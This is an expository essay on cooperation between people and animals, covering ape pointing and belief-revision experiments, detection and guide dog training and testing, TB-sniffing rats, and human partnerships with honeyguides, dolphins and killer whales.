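The bonobo sat across a table from a partner and watched a second person hide food under one of three cups. During the hiding, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups. In half of the 48 test trials the barrier had a window, so the partner could see where the food went, and it was opaque in the rest. Once the barrier was gone, the partner wondered aloud where the food was and waited ten seconds before choosing a cup. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

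The bonobos pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner when the partner had not seen where the food was hidden, and their odds of pointing at all were about 3.4 times as high. Catherine Crockford, who was not involved, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect. When the researchers tested one bonobo with nobody opposite him, he pointed less, so he wasn't just reaching for the food.

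Townrow and Krupenye conclude that the bonobos recognised their partner's ignorance. Tauzin offers a simpler explanation in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025). Before the test, the bonobos had many practice trials in which the partner saw the food being hidden and found it without help, so they may have learned not to point when he could see. With the opaque barrier, a bonobo that didn't point got food only when the partner guessed right, about one time in three. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but the bonobos could have learned during practice or earlier in life. In a previous experiment with more apes and no such practice, Tauzin and colleagues found that apes didn't adjust their pointing to what their partner knew.

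*Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (Royka and Santos, 2025) raises another objection, that the bonobos may have had no idea what the partner knew. A prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window will point at the key outside without wondering whether the stranger has noticed it. Royka and Santos propose testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when such a person picks the right place out of 50 on the first try.

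These objections bear more on what the bonobos understood than on what they gained. On any of these accounts, a bonobo could get a more generally capable person to act on something only the bonobo had seen, and it made the effort mostly when the person needed the help.

### Weighing the evidence

An animal that can judge evidence for itself depends less on the person who provides it. In 2025 an international team reported five experiments on whether chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. The University of Portsmouth's *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs when presented with new evidence* (2025) summarises the basic method. A chimpanzee got a clue about which of two boxes held food and chose one. It then got a clue that favoured the other box and could choose again.

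In the first two experiments, the chimpanzees tended to switch their choice when the second clue was stronger than the first, and to keep it when the second clue was weaker. A rattling box was weaker evidence than a view of the food through a window, but stronger than a trail of crumbs. Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, reports that the chimpanzees' choices followed the evidence about 80% of the time across the five experiments, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

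A chimpanzee could pass these two tests by always following the most exciting clue, so the other experiments were harder. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes a version with three boxes, one with strong evidence of food, one with weak evidence and one with none. When the experimenters took away the box with strong evidence, the chimpanzees chose the one with weak evidence, so they had kept track of it. In another version, a second rattle from the same box persuaded them less than the sound of another piece of food dropping in, apparently because they recognised that the repeated rattle added no new information.

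In the last experiment, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then undermined that evidence by taking a stone out of the box. Chimpanzees often switched to the other box, although they had learned nothing new about it.

The chimpanzees might have switched because the stone disappointed them, without connecting it to the rattle. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference talk on this research, describes a control. In some trials the experimenter revealed a leaf, which could not have made the noise, and the chimpanzees switched less often. Chimpanzees eat leaves, so the leaf may have disappointed them less. But a visual version gave the same result without that problem. The chimpanzees had seen what looked like food through blurry glass, and they switched more often if the experimenter revealed a picture of an apple than if the screen turned out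 to be clear.

This protects an animal in a way that checking outcomes can't, because these chimpanzees rejected a misleading clue before they lost any food. But they could do this only because chimpanzees understand stones and rattles.

The talk also describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees chose a box and then saw a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had looked at evidence, but not what the evidence was. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), so the experiment needs repeating. If the result is replicated, it would suggest that chimpanzees can give weight to evidence they haven't seen, based on who was in a position to see it.

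## How working animals and handlers divide decisions

In most pointing experiments, only the person knows where the food is, but working animals often perceive things their handlers can't. A guide dog can see a car that its blind owner can't, and a detection dog can smell explosives in a suitcase that looks ordinary to its handler. The person and the animal therefore need a way to settle who decides what, and the person needs a way to find out whether the animal is right.

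### Training with rewards

A trainer can't tell a dog what its job is, so the dog has to learn from what happens after it acts. To teach a dog to find explosives, a trainer might go through these stages:

1. Let the dog sniff the target odour, and give it food or a toy at once.
2. Hold back the reward until the dog does something people can recognise, such as sitting beside the odour. This is its alert.
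3. Put out other smells as well, and reward only alerts to the target.
4. Say a word such as "seek" before each search, until the word alone starts the dog searching. The word is now a cue.
5. Reward only some of the correct alerts, at irregular intervals.
6. Practise in new rooms, vehicles and containers.

The fifth stage changes the reward schedule, the rule for which correct responses earn a reward. A dog that has always got a treat for sitting soon gives up when the treats stop, while a dog used to irregular rewards keeps going for longer. That persistence helps on a real search, which may turn up nothing for days. But the rewards can't stop altogether. PetPlace's *Training a Guide Dog* warns that a guide dog may forget to refuse dangerous commands if its owner never praises it for refusing.

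Dogs need the sixth stage because they often fail to apply what they have learned to things that differ from the training examples. *Canine Olfaction* describes an experiment with dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When researchers gave them four explosive mixtures that contained it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one.

Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, found similar gaps when they tested 56 working teams in the United States. At one site they taped the boxes shut, and only 5% of teams found one explosive on the first day. Many handlers said they didn't normally train with closed boxes. On the second day, when fewer teams took part, 67% found it. The dogs also gave many false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers label containers with these pens and store explosives in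 these bags, so some dogs had probably learned to respond to the smell of training materials as well as explosives.

### Rewards or punishment

Trainers can also use aversive methods, such as a jerk on the lead or an electric shock from a collar. In *Does training method matter?*, Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) compared 92 pet dogs trained with rewards, aversive methods or a mixture. According to the summary in *Improving dog training methods*, dogs that experienced aversive methods showed more signs of stress during training and a larger rise in the stress hormone cortisol afterwards.

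The researchers also tested the dogs for pessimism. In this kind of test, a dog learns that a bowl in one place holds food and a bowl in another place is empty. Researchers then put a bowl between the two places and time how quickly the dog approaches it. A dog that approaches slowly seems to expect an empty bowl. Dogs trained only with aversive methods were more pessimistic than the rest.

The owners in that study had chosen the training themselves, so the dogs may have differed to begin with. *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods*, a 2021 study, partly addressed this problem by comparing pairs of dogs matched for breed, sex and age, and found the difference its title describes. But people who punish their dogs may also treat them differently in other ways, which matching the dogs doesn't control for.

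A project with 63 pet dogs avoided this by assigning each dog to a method. The dogs had problems off the lead, such as not coming when called, and got up to 150 minutes of training over five days. Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers taught 21 dogs with electronic collars and 21 without. Other trainers taught the last 21 mainly with rewards. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) reports that dogs in the reward group obeyed the first command more often than the others, and responded faster than the dogs with collars. *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues, 2014) reports that dogs with collars spent more time tense and yawned more than dogs in the reward group, but their cortisol was not reliably higher. Because the reward group had different trainers, some of its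 advantage may have come from their skill. Even so, the collars did not produce the better obedience that might have justified the stress.

Sargisson and McLean (2021), in a commentary with the same title as the 2020 paper, object that the paper's conclusions go well beyond its results. In New Zealand, for example, trainers give hunting dogs an intense shock near a stuffed kiwi so that the dogs will leave live kiwis alone. Cooper, Mills and China (2021), in *Response*, defend their statistics and point out that they made no specific recommendations about legislation. The evidence favours rewards for everyday obedience, but an experiment on "come" and "sit" can't show whether rewards would also stop dogs from attacking kiwis.

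### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs have to obey most commands and refuse a few. In 1928 Morris Frank and his dog Buddy impressed onlookers by crossing a dangerous street in New York. Frank co-founded The Seeing Eye, whose *Seeing Eye Dogs* explains that the school's dogs learn to ignore a command to cross against traffic or step off a subway platform. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience.

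Guide dogs can't read traffic lights, so dog and handler share the decision to cross a street. According to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *How does a dog know when to cross the street*, the blind handler judges the traffic by its sound and tells the dog to go forward, and the dog goes only if it is safe. The handler also has to know the route. A Seeing Eye spokesperson told the American Kennel Club, for *7 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Guide Dogs*, that the dogs' job is to look out for hazards, not to navigate like a GPS.

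A dog can be taught both to obey "forward" and to ignore it, because it only has to learn that walking on earns praise when the way is clear and that stopping earns praise when it isn't. It doesn't need to understand what a car would do to its owner. An instructor can give the command just as a colleague drives a car across the dog's path, and reward the dog for holding still. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* notes that trainers used aversive methods to teach this 20 or 30 years ago. The dog must also watch for things that are no danger to itself, such as a branch that it can walk under but its owner can't.

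Guide dog instructors typically wear blindfolds for part of the training, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, so that the dog gets used to working with someone who can't see. The blindfold also helps test whether the dog notices kerbs for itself. An instructor who can see may slow down slightly before a kerb, and a dog that stops there could be copying the instructor.

A guide dog can go when it should refuse, or refuse when the way is clear. The second mistake is safer but can leave the owner stuck. When a dog stops, the owner can listen again or feel ahead with a foot. These checks may reveal a kerb or a barrier but not a quiet car. Most accounts of how reliably the dogs refuse come from the schools that train them, which have an interest in describing their dogs as dependable.

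Schools also limit the dog's initiative. Pilot Dogs' *Anticipation* (2023), a guide for owners, advises them to generally prevent the dog from acting before or without a command, except when they need help finding a particular place, such as a shop entrance. This caution makes sense because a blind owner whose dog suddenly turns left may not know whether it is avoiding a hole or following a smell.

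### Who leads on a walk

To see how blind people and their dogs share the lead, researchers watched British and Hungarian guide-dog owners on half-hour walks around their neighbourhoods and recorded which partner began each action. They also set up an obstacle course for guide dogs with their blind owners and for pet dogs with blindfolded owners.

Guide dogs more often began moves around obstacles or steps up onto something, while their owners more often began other actions. Neither partner usually began many actions in a row. The researchers suggested that domestication had favoured dogs that can pass the lead back and forth. That is possible, but the study did not compare dogs with wolves, and pet dogs also get daily practice at walking with people.

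A close bond doesn't seem to explain how well a pair works together. Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues (2002), in *Does dog-human attachment affect their inter-specific cooperation*, compared pet dogs, guide dogs and police dogs on an obstacle course. The groups performed differently, but their attachment to their owners did not differ reliably. Only anxiety, one part of the attachment measure, was related to performance. The researchers concluded that training matters more than the relationship.

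People can find it hard to let a guide dog lead. Optometry Times' *Research highlights guide dogs' decision-making in supporting visually-impaired handlers* (2026) describes a study in which Astrid Huopalainen and Suvi Satama interviewed and observed guide-dog owners in Finland. One owner had trained assistance dogs for 20 years while sighted and was used to dogs that followed every command. After losing their sight, this owner said, "I had to relinquish control and trust the dog".

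When a working animal and its handler divide decisions, whoever has better information about a decision makes it. For example, a guide dog's handler chooses the destination because the dog doesn't know about a dentist's appointment, but the dog decides whether the next step is safe because it can see a hole that the handler can't.

### How accurate detection animals are

The organisation APOPO trains African giant pouched rats to find landmines and tuberculosis. In 2011 Alan Poling and colleagues reported that APOPO's rats had searched 93,400 square metres of land in Mozambique and found 41 mines. People with metal detectors then checked the same land and found no mines that the rats had missed.

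To detect tuberculosis, the rats sniff patients' sputum, usually after a clinic has examined it under a microscope. *Rats sniff out pulmonary tuberculosis from sputum*, a 2021 review, combined seven studies covering 24,600 patients. *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2015) reports a test with weaker results and compares it with an earlier test. The following table shows these results and those of the best explosives team that Karpinsky and colleagues tested.

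| Test | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rats, seven studies combined | 81% of patients with tuberculosis | 27% of patients without it |
| Rats, earlier test with ten rats | 82% | 36% |
| Rats, 2015 test with seven rats | 57% | 20% |
| Best explosives dog and handler | 88% of explosives | 6% of blanks and distractors |

The last two rat tests counted a patient as positive if at least two rats responded. This partly explains why ten rats found more cases than seven but also raised more false alarms. If each rat wrongly responded to 10% of healthy patients, independently of the others, at least two of seven rats would respond to 15% of healthy patients, and at least two of ten would respond to 26%. People can therefore choose whether to risk more missed cases or more false alarms by changing the number of rats or how many must respond.

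Even good rats produce many false alarms when most patients are healthy. If 100 of 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, the combined figures imply that the rats will pick out 81 of them and 239 healthy people, so only about a quarter of the positives are real. Laboratories therefore use a more sensitive kind of microscopy to recheck the samples the rats pick out, according to *Tuberculosis diagnostic technology*. The rats still save a great deal of work, because a rat can check as many samples in 20 minutes as a technician with an ordinary microscope can in four days, according to *Reproducibility of African giant pouched rats detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. *Using giant African pouched rats to detect tuberculosis in human sputum samples* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 2010 clinics found 1,671 patients with tuberculosis by microscopy, and the rats led to another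 716.

A trainer can't smell tuberculosis, but can mix known positive samples in with the unknown ones and reward the rat only for responding to the known positives. These hidden controls show how often the rat is right. They also keep the trainer from rewarding false alarms, which would teach the rat to respond to everything.

Karpinsky and colleagues tested a standard that requires a team to find 90% of the explosives with false alerts below 10%. None of the explosives teams met it, and of the 54 that completed at least a full day, 46 found less than 70%. Several of the explosives are hard for trainers to get, so these teams might do better with materials they know, and the dogs may also have been tired. But all were working teams, and without a test using hidden explosives, their handlers might never have learned how much the dogs were missing.

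### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When asked a question, Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. He could often answer strangers too, and a panel of experts found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found in experiments that Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or when blinkers hid the questioner from view. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping at that moment, and got food for doing so.

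Hans's questioners did not know they were giving the answer away. Even Pfungst found it hard to stop doing this, as DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) note in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search*. Hans was skilled at paying close attention to people, which also helps dogs follow a pointing hand. But the horse's answer was not evidence of what the sum came to, because he got it from the person who had asked.

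### The red paper experiment

A detection dog could mislead its handler in the same way. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested this with 18 certified teams that searched for drugs or explosives. They used four rooms in a church, none of which contained a target (UC Davis, 2011). They told the handlers that each room might hold up to three targets and that red paper would mark a target in two of the rooms. One room had only the paper, another had a hidden decoy such as sausage or a tennis ball, a third had both in the same spot, and the last had neither. Each team searched every room twice.

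The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them mistaken. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* reports that the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, which isn't surprising, since the handlers expected targets everywhere. But in the rooms with red paper, the alerts clustered at the paper, which drew more of them than the sausage and the tennis balls did.

Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, point out several weaknesses in the study. The researchers had briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into every room to keep up the pretence, so some smell may have lingered. They ran no searches in rooms that had never held drugs or explosives. They also made no video, so nobody can tell whether the handlers cued their dogs or just reported alerts that the dogs hadn't given.

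Lingering smell could explain some of the 225 alerts, but not why they clustered at pieces of paper. The missing video is a more serious problem for working out what the dogs did. It matters less to a driver, because the police search the car whether the dog or the handler made the mistake.

DeChant and colleagues ran a follow-up with 20 professional and 39 sport teams. Each team searched three areas, the last of which was empty. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets, and didn't tell the rest how many there were. False alerts in the empty area were common whether or not handlers had been told the number, and the rates didn't differ reliably between the two groups. Overall, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert there.

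This is weak evidence against Lit's result, because the information hardly changed what the handlers expected. Many had missed a target earlier, so they had reason to think one was left. The videos also showed the opposite error. When professional teams missed a target, the dog had usually sniffed at it longer than at a similar spot nearby, by about 9.5 seconds on average. Some of the dogs had probably noticed the smell, but their handlers didn't report it.

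### Tests that neither partner can influence

Some police work gives handlers little chance to discover such mistakes. A police dog handler in Washington State told NPR that the dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that they alert about 99% of the time. The officers may well be right about the cars, but an alert that common adds almost no evidence. If a dog alerts to 99% of cars, an alert can multiply the chance that a car contains drugs by at most 1/0.99, which would raise a 50% chance to about 50.5%.

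When a dog alerts to a car and officers find no drugs, handlers often say that drugs had been there earlier. This can be true, which makes the dog's record on the road hard to judge. In 2011 the Florida Supreme Court wanted to see such records anyway. The US Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2013, reasoning that controlled tests better measure a dog's reliability. This makes the assessment depend heavily on how well people design the tests.

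*Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a 2026 experiment with explosives dogs, shows how researchers can keep the handler from influencing the result:

1. The target is in one of several boxes, and neither the handler nor the operator in charge knows which.
2. The handler sends the dog to search and turns away from it.
3. The operator watches by video and enters the number of the box where the dog alerts.
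4. A green light tells the handler that the dog was right, and a red light that it was wrong.
5. The handler rewards the dog after a green light and silently leads it out after a red one.

Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a similar certification test for police teams in the Pacific Northwest. He rolls dice to decide where the drugs go, so sometimes several searches in a row have no drugs. Helfers told NPR that some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers "didn't trust their dog" and kept searching until they thought they saw an alert.

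A guide dog can check its owner's "forward" command against what it sees, such as an approaching car. A detection dog's handler can't independently check the dog's answer, so someone else has to test the dog by hiding a target and keeping its location secret from the handler. These tests cover only the situations people think to set up, so a dog that passes with open boxes can still miss a target in a sealed one.

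### What the animal gets

People decide what food, rest, play and medical care a working animal gets, and when it retires. Even a guide dog, which can refuse to step into a road, can't ask for a shorter working day. An animal's reward also doesn't grow with the value of its work. A police dog gets the same toy or treat however much cash officers seize after its alert. A former police handler told NPR that some departments care mainly about that amount, which occasionally reaches a million dollars.

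An animal has some control over how hard it works. A handler in *Insights from the field* (2026) reports that a dog lent to someone else worked, but not at its best, "because it requires that emotional connection". People therefore have a reason to treat a dog well where poor treatment shows in its work, but less reason to provide things that the dog enjoys and can work without. One of the Finnish guide-dog owners said, "I feel bad that I can't even throw him the ball".

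Dogs that are bad at guiding often get an easier life. Most puppies that guide-dog schools breed never qualify, according to Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead*. Some go into other service work and others become family pets. A dog that dislikes guiding may escape it by doing it badly, but only if the school notices and lets it go.

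## Honeyguides, dolphins and other partners that are free to leave

Unlike a guide dog, which depends on people to release it from work it dislikes, wild animals can leave. A few still seek people out and work with them for food, although nobody has trained, owned or bred them. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022), two such partnerships survive. Birds called greater honeyguides lead people to bees' nests in parts of Africa, and dolphins fish alongside people in Brazil and Myanmar. Partnerships with killer whales, and probably with wolves, have died out.

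### Following a honeyguide

The greater honeyguide eats insects and beeswax. It knows where bees nest but can rarely reach the wax, because African honeybees sting fiercely and often nest in tree holes with narrow entrances. People can open a nest with smoke and an axe but have trouble finding one. In 1588 a Portuguese missionary in what is now Mozambique described a small brown bird that nibbled the wax candles in his church and led men to bees, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

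Much of the recent research comes from the Niassa Special Reserve in northern Mozambique, where Yao honey hunters work with the birds almost every day. A hunt usually goes like this:

1. The hunter walks through the woodland making a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm".
2. A honeyguide comes close and chatters. Sometimes the bird makes the first approach.
3. The bird flies from tree to tree while the hunter follows and keeps calling.
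4. Near the nest, the bird usually changes its call, then goes silent and perches.
5. The hunter finds the nest, smokes out the bees, cuts open the tree and takes the honey.
6. The hunter leaves some wax behind, and the bird comes down to eat it.

Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) tracked 20 of these hunts by GPS in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, and the birds led people an average of about 300 metres. The bird stays out of reach, where the hunter can't easily hurt it, so it does not have to trust the hunter with its safety. The hunter can still waste the bird's time and keep the wax.

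### The right call in the right place

In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested whether the Yao call attracts honeyguides. They walked through the reserve with hunters, playing one of three recordings: the Yao call, a person shouting ordinary words, or another bird (a ring-necked dove, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans*, 2016). *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* reports that a honeyguide guided them on about 66% of walks with the Yao call and 33% with the other sounds. A honeyguide led them to a nest on 54% of walks with the call and 17% without it.

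The call seems to do more than attract a bird, and may encourage it to keep guiding. By these figures, about 82% of the walks on which a bird guided ended at a bees' nest if the hunters used the call, compared with about half if they didn't. However, the number of walks was small.

Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania use a melodious whistle instead. In 2023 Spottiswoode and Wood, in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, tested both calls in both places. They made 75 half-hour walks in Tanzania and 77 quarter-hour walks in Mozambique, and recorded how often a honeyguide began to guide:

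| Sound | Tanzania | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Honey hunter shouting his name | 26.1% | 50% |

The birds responded most to the local call in each place, probably because they had learned which call leads to wax. Each call carried about equally well in both landscapes, so sound quality doesn't explain the difference. An inborn liking for certain sounds doesn't explain it either, since the birds would then have liked the same sounds everywhere. They can't have learned the call from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other species' nests. They might learn from their own hunts or by watching other honeyguides at harvests, but nobody has tested which.

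The local call signals to a bird that a person is looking for honey and probably knows how to open a nest. Other people, such as herders or tourists, may have no axe and no interest in bees. But the call is a poor sign that the person will leave the bird any wax, since a hunter who means to keep it all can make the call just as well.

Hunters also have a reason to keep to the local call. Spottiswoode and Wood estimate that a hunter in the Hadza area who uses the local whistle would find 2.8 nests an hour, compared with 1.2 for one who uses the Yao call. Calls can also differ over much shorter distances. The University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* describes dialects of the Yao call within the Niassa reserve, where hunters who moved to another village seemed to adopt the version used there.

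### Why Hadza hunters hide the wax

Hadza hunters find about 3.3 bee nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it, and the nests the birds lead them to contain more honey. *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014) estimates that honeyguides help the Hadza get 8–10% of their diet.

The Hadza don't repay the birds on purpose. Wood's team saw them hide, bury and burn honeycomb that a bird could have eaten. The hunters told Wood they did this to keep the bird hungry, so it would lead them to more nests. The birds usually still find some scraps (Hathaway 2014, *Hadza foragers say hungry honeyguides lead them to more honey*). Hunters in some other cultures keep the birds hungry by pretending not to notice a nest.

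This looks like exploitation, because the hunters deliberately leave the bird less than it could have had. A fairer arrangement is feasible, since the Yao sometimes leave as much as 1.5 kg of wax. The case is less clear if the hunters are right about hunger, because a Hadza family that relies on honey would then lose food by being generous.

It's hard to tell whether hunger makes the birds guide more. The Tanzanian birds answered the local call on more walks than the Mozambican birds did, but the Tanzanian walks were twice as long and honeyguides were scarcer in Tanzania. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues know of no evidence that honeyguides cooperate less where people withhold wax. Withholding it could still harm them, though. A bird may guide for scraps because it has no better way to get wax, and still be thinner than a bird in Mozambique.

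### Birds that eat what another bird found

Even hunters who leave wax for honeyguides may not be feeding the bird that helped them, because other honeyguides, honey badgers and civets also come to eat it. Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Guides and cheats*, put coloured rings on honeyguides in Niassa to see which birds guided and which ate the wax. In 180 encounters with 91 birds, the bird was guiding 38% of the time and otherwise looking for wax it hadn't helped find, though many birds did both.

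Honeyguides can eat without guiding, but guiding seems to improve a bird's chance of reaching the wax first. The guiding bird arrived first at nine of 23 harvests (39%). Cram and colleagues estimate that about 24 honeyguides were within earshot of a typical hunt, so the guide would have been first only about 6% of the time by chance. Arriving first matters because honeyguides prefer the clean white wax, which goes quickly. Lloyd-Jones, St Clair and colleagues (2022) suggest in *When wax wanes* that the other wax-eaters help to keep the partnership stable by leaving little for latecomers.

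This also gives a hunter less personal reason to leave extra wax. Most of the birds that eat it did not guide that hunter, and any of them may guide someone else next time.

### Birds that lead people to snakes

Honey hunters across Africa have long said that a honeyguide sometimes leads people to a dangerous animal. In some cultures, people believe the bird does this to punish someone who failed to leave it wax. If so, the bird could both enforce fair treatment and deceive the people who follow it.

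In 2018, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues recorded four hunts, out of 108 with a clear destination, in which honeyguides led people to other animals instead of bees. The animals were a puff adder, a black mamba, a rock python and a dead galago, a small nocturnal primate. The birds behaved as they do at a bees' nest, going silent on arrival and, in most cases, perching nearby. People searched around the mamba for about ten minutes and found no bees. Two of the researchers saw no other cases like these in about 350 successful hunts in other years.

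To test the punishment idea, the team checked how often hunters had recently harvested nests nearby, which would have given the local birds wax. Before the four odd cases, hunters had harvested an average of 31% of the nests that birds had shown them, compared with 57% before seven ordinary hunts. The lower rate fits punishment, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the same birds were involved. The python case came five minutes after hunters had left a nest unharvested, which does look like punishment, but the galago was dead and posed no danger to the hunters.

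A better argument against punishment is that the bird would probably gain little from it. The bird would have to recognise the stingy hunter, meet that person again and get them to behave better, but each hunter in Niassa ranges over more than 800 square kilometres and deals with many birds. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues think the birds made a mistake. A honeyguide remembers many places, and it may occasionally confuse somewhere it saw a snake with somewhere it saw bees. That seems the most likely explanation, although the main evidence for it is that the other explanations fit worse.

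The mistakes may still help the birds. The Yao see them as friendly warnings, according to Mongabay's *Malice or memory lapse* (2025). When the researchers asked 21 Yao hunters why they leave wax, all said it encourages the birds to show them bees and warn them of danger. A hunter who believes this has a reason to leave wax even if the bird never meant to warn anyone.

### Dolphins and net fishers at Laguna

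Fishers at Laguna in southern Brazil have worked with wild bottlenose dolphins for more than a century. They stand in shallow, murky water with throwing nets and wait for the dolphins to drive schools of mullet towards the shore. When a dolphin dives suddenly with its back arched, or slaps the water with its head or tail, the fishers take this as a sign of where the fish are and cast their nets.

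Researchers can easily measure the fishers' gain by counting the fish in their nets. The dolphins' gain is harder to measure because visibility in the water is at most 1.5 metres, so nobody can see them feeding. *Deep learning with self-supervision and uncertainty regularization to count fish* describes how researchers put a sonar camera in the water at the main fishing beach for 18 days in 2018 and recorded more than 105 hours of video, which let them see how many mullet were there. Mauricio Cantor and colleagues, who published the main results in 2023, also filmed from drones and listened to the dolphins' echolocation clicks, which change when a dolphin closes in on a fish.

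When dolphins and fishers acted at the same time, the dolphins were nearly three times as likely to succeed and the fishers 17 times as likely to catch mullet, according to *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a 2025 review. The nets seem to help the dolphins by breaking up the school and confusing the fish. A fisher who casts blindly into murky water catches almost nothing, so any help produces a large ratio, while a dolphin can hunt by itself. The fishers' higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that they benefit more than the dolphins.

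The sonar counts help to address the possibility that dolphins and fishers both act when fish are plentiful, and so would have done well anyway. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, a 2026 study from Laguna, also supports the conclusion that fishers benefit from working with dolphins.

Cantor's team also used years of photographs of individual dolphins to estimate survival, which was about 13% higher for those that worked with fishers. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than the feeding results, because the dolphins were not assigned to groups at random. Dolphins that spend their time near the fishing beach may survive better partly because they meet fewer of the illegal nets set elsewhere in the lagoon. If the fishers keep them there, that would still be a benefit of the partnership, but it would not come from catching more fish.

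The same researchers projected that the partnership could disappear if mullet continued to decline and fishers lost interest. With fewer fish, the two sides have less reason to wait for each other. According to the 2025 review, one partner could then gain nothing or even lose fish to the other.

### The killer whales of Twofold Bay

Killer whales once helped people hunt larger whales at Twofold Bay, near Eden in south-eastern Australia. They drove the larger whales towards the shore, where crews that included Aboriginal whalers killed them with harpoons and lances. The crews then left the carcass in the water for a time so the killer whales could eat the tongue and lips. Van der Wal and colleagues accept this as real cooperation and report that it is thought to have lasted nearly 100 years.

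The legend centres on one killer whale, Old Tom, whose skeleton is in Eden's museum. In popular accounts, Old Tom led the group for many decades and fetched the whalers when there was a whale in the bay. But scientists estimated from its teeth that the animal was about 35, so the stories may combine several killer whales. It's also hard to know what Old Tom meant by splashing near the whaling station, since the people who recorded it already believed it was a summons.

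Van der Wal and colleagues say the partnership ended when European settlers forced Indigenous people out of the area. Cram and colleagues partly blame the accidental killing of one of the most cooperative killer whales. Both could be true, and by then there were also few whales left to hunt.

### Partner choice and by-product benefit

By-product benefit is one of two ideas biologists use to help explain why animals gain from people in these cases. The animal benefits as a side effect of something a person does for selfish reasons. A honey hunter has to open the nest to get the honey, and this exposes wax whether or not the hunter cares about the bird. When a fisher throws a net to catch mullet, it scatters fish towards the dolphins.

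An animal that benefits from a by-product of what people do can benefit even when they are indifferent to it, but people can still deliberately remove the benefit. Hadza hunters do this when they bury the comb that honeyguides would eat, although they can't easily remove every scrap.

The other idea is partner choice, in which an animal or person works with good partners and avoids bad ones. Honeyguides do this by responding to the local call, which leads them to people who can open nests. At Laguna, *Bottlenose dolphins are sensitive to human attentional features, including eye functionality* notes that dolphins change how they hunt only when the fishers respond properly to their cues. The fishers also choose their partners, as more of them come to the beach when "good" dolphins are there, according to *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins*,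 and some can recognise individual dolphins.

These animals clearly choose useful people, but there is much less evidence that they avoid unfair ones. A honeyguide could punish a stingy hunter by guiding someone else, without leading anyone to a snake. But it would have to remember the hunter and find a more generous one nearby, so it would gain nothing by switching in a place where everyone hides the wax.

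The bird also has few other helpers. Researchers who interviewed nearly 400 honey hunters found only patchy evidence for naturalists' old stories of honeyguides leading honey badgers to bees, according to the University of Cambridge's *Birds and the badgers*. A honeyguide can live on insects, so it will stop guiding if the wax isn't worth the effort. This limits how badly people can treat it, but only weakly, because without them it would get almost no wax.

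Being free to leave protects these animals from overwork and injury more than it protects them from getting less than a fair share of the food. Unlike a shepherd with a sheepdog, a honey hunter can't make an exhausted honeyguide keep working. But the hunter can keep nearly all the wax and still find a bird willing to guide the next day.

### When people no longer need the animal

People are also free to leave. Honey hunters need honeyguides less when they can keep bees or buy sugar, and the partnership has vanished from many parts of Africa. In some places people have moved to cities, or governments have barred them from the protected areas where the birds live.

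*Cooperation, ecology and behaviour in the honeyguide-human mutualism* (Lloyd-Jones, 2024) reports that hunters and birds in Niassa worked together at a steady rate from 2017 to 2022. The practice is also still common in Eswatini, but mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 83 honey hunters and beekeepers. All 77 who used honeyguides said that they rewarded the bird, though about 5% had sometimes hidden wax. These hunters treat the birds well, but boys who hunt honey for fun could easily give it up for another pastime.

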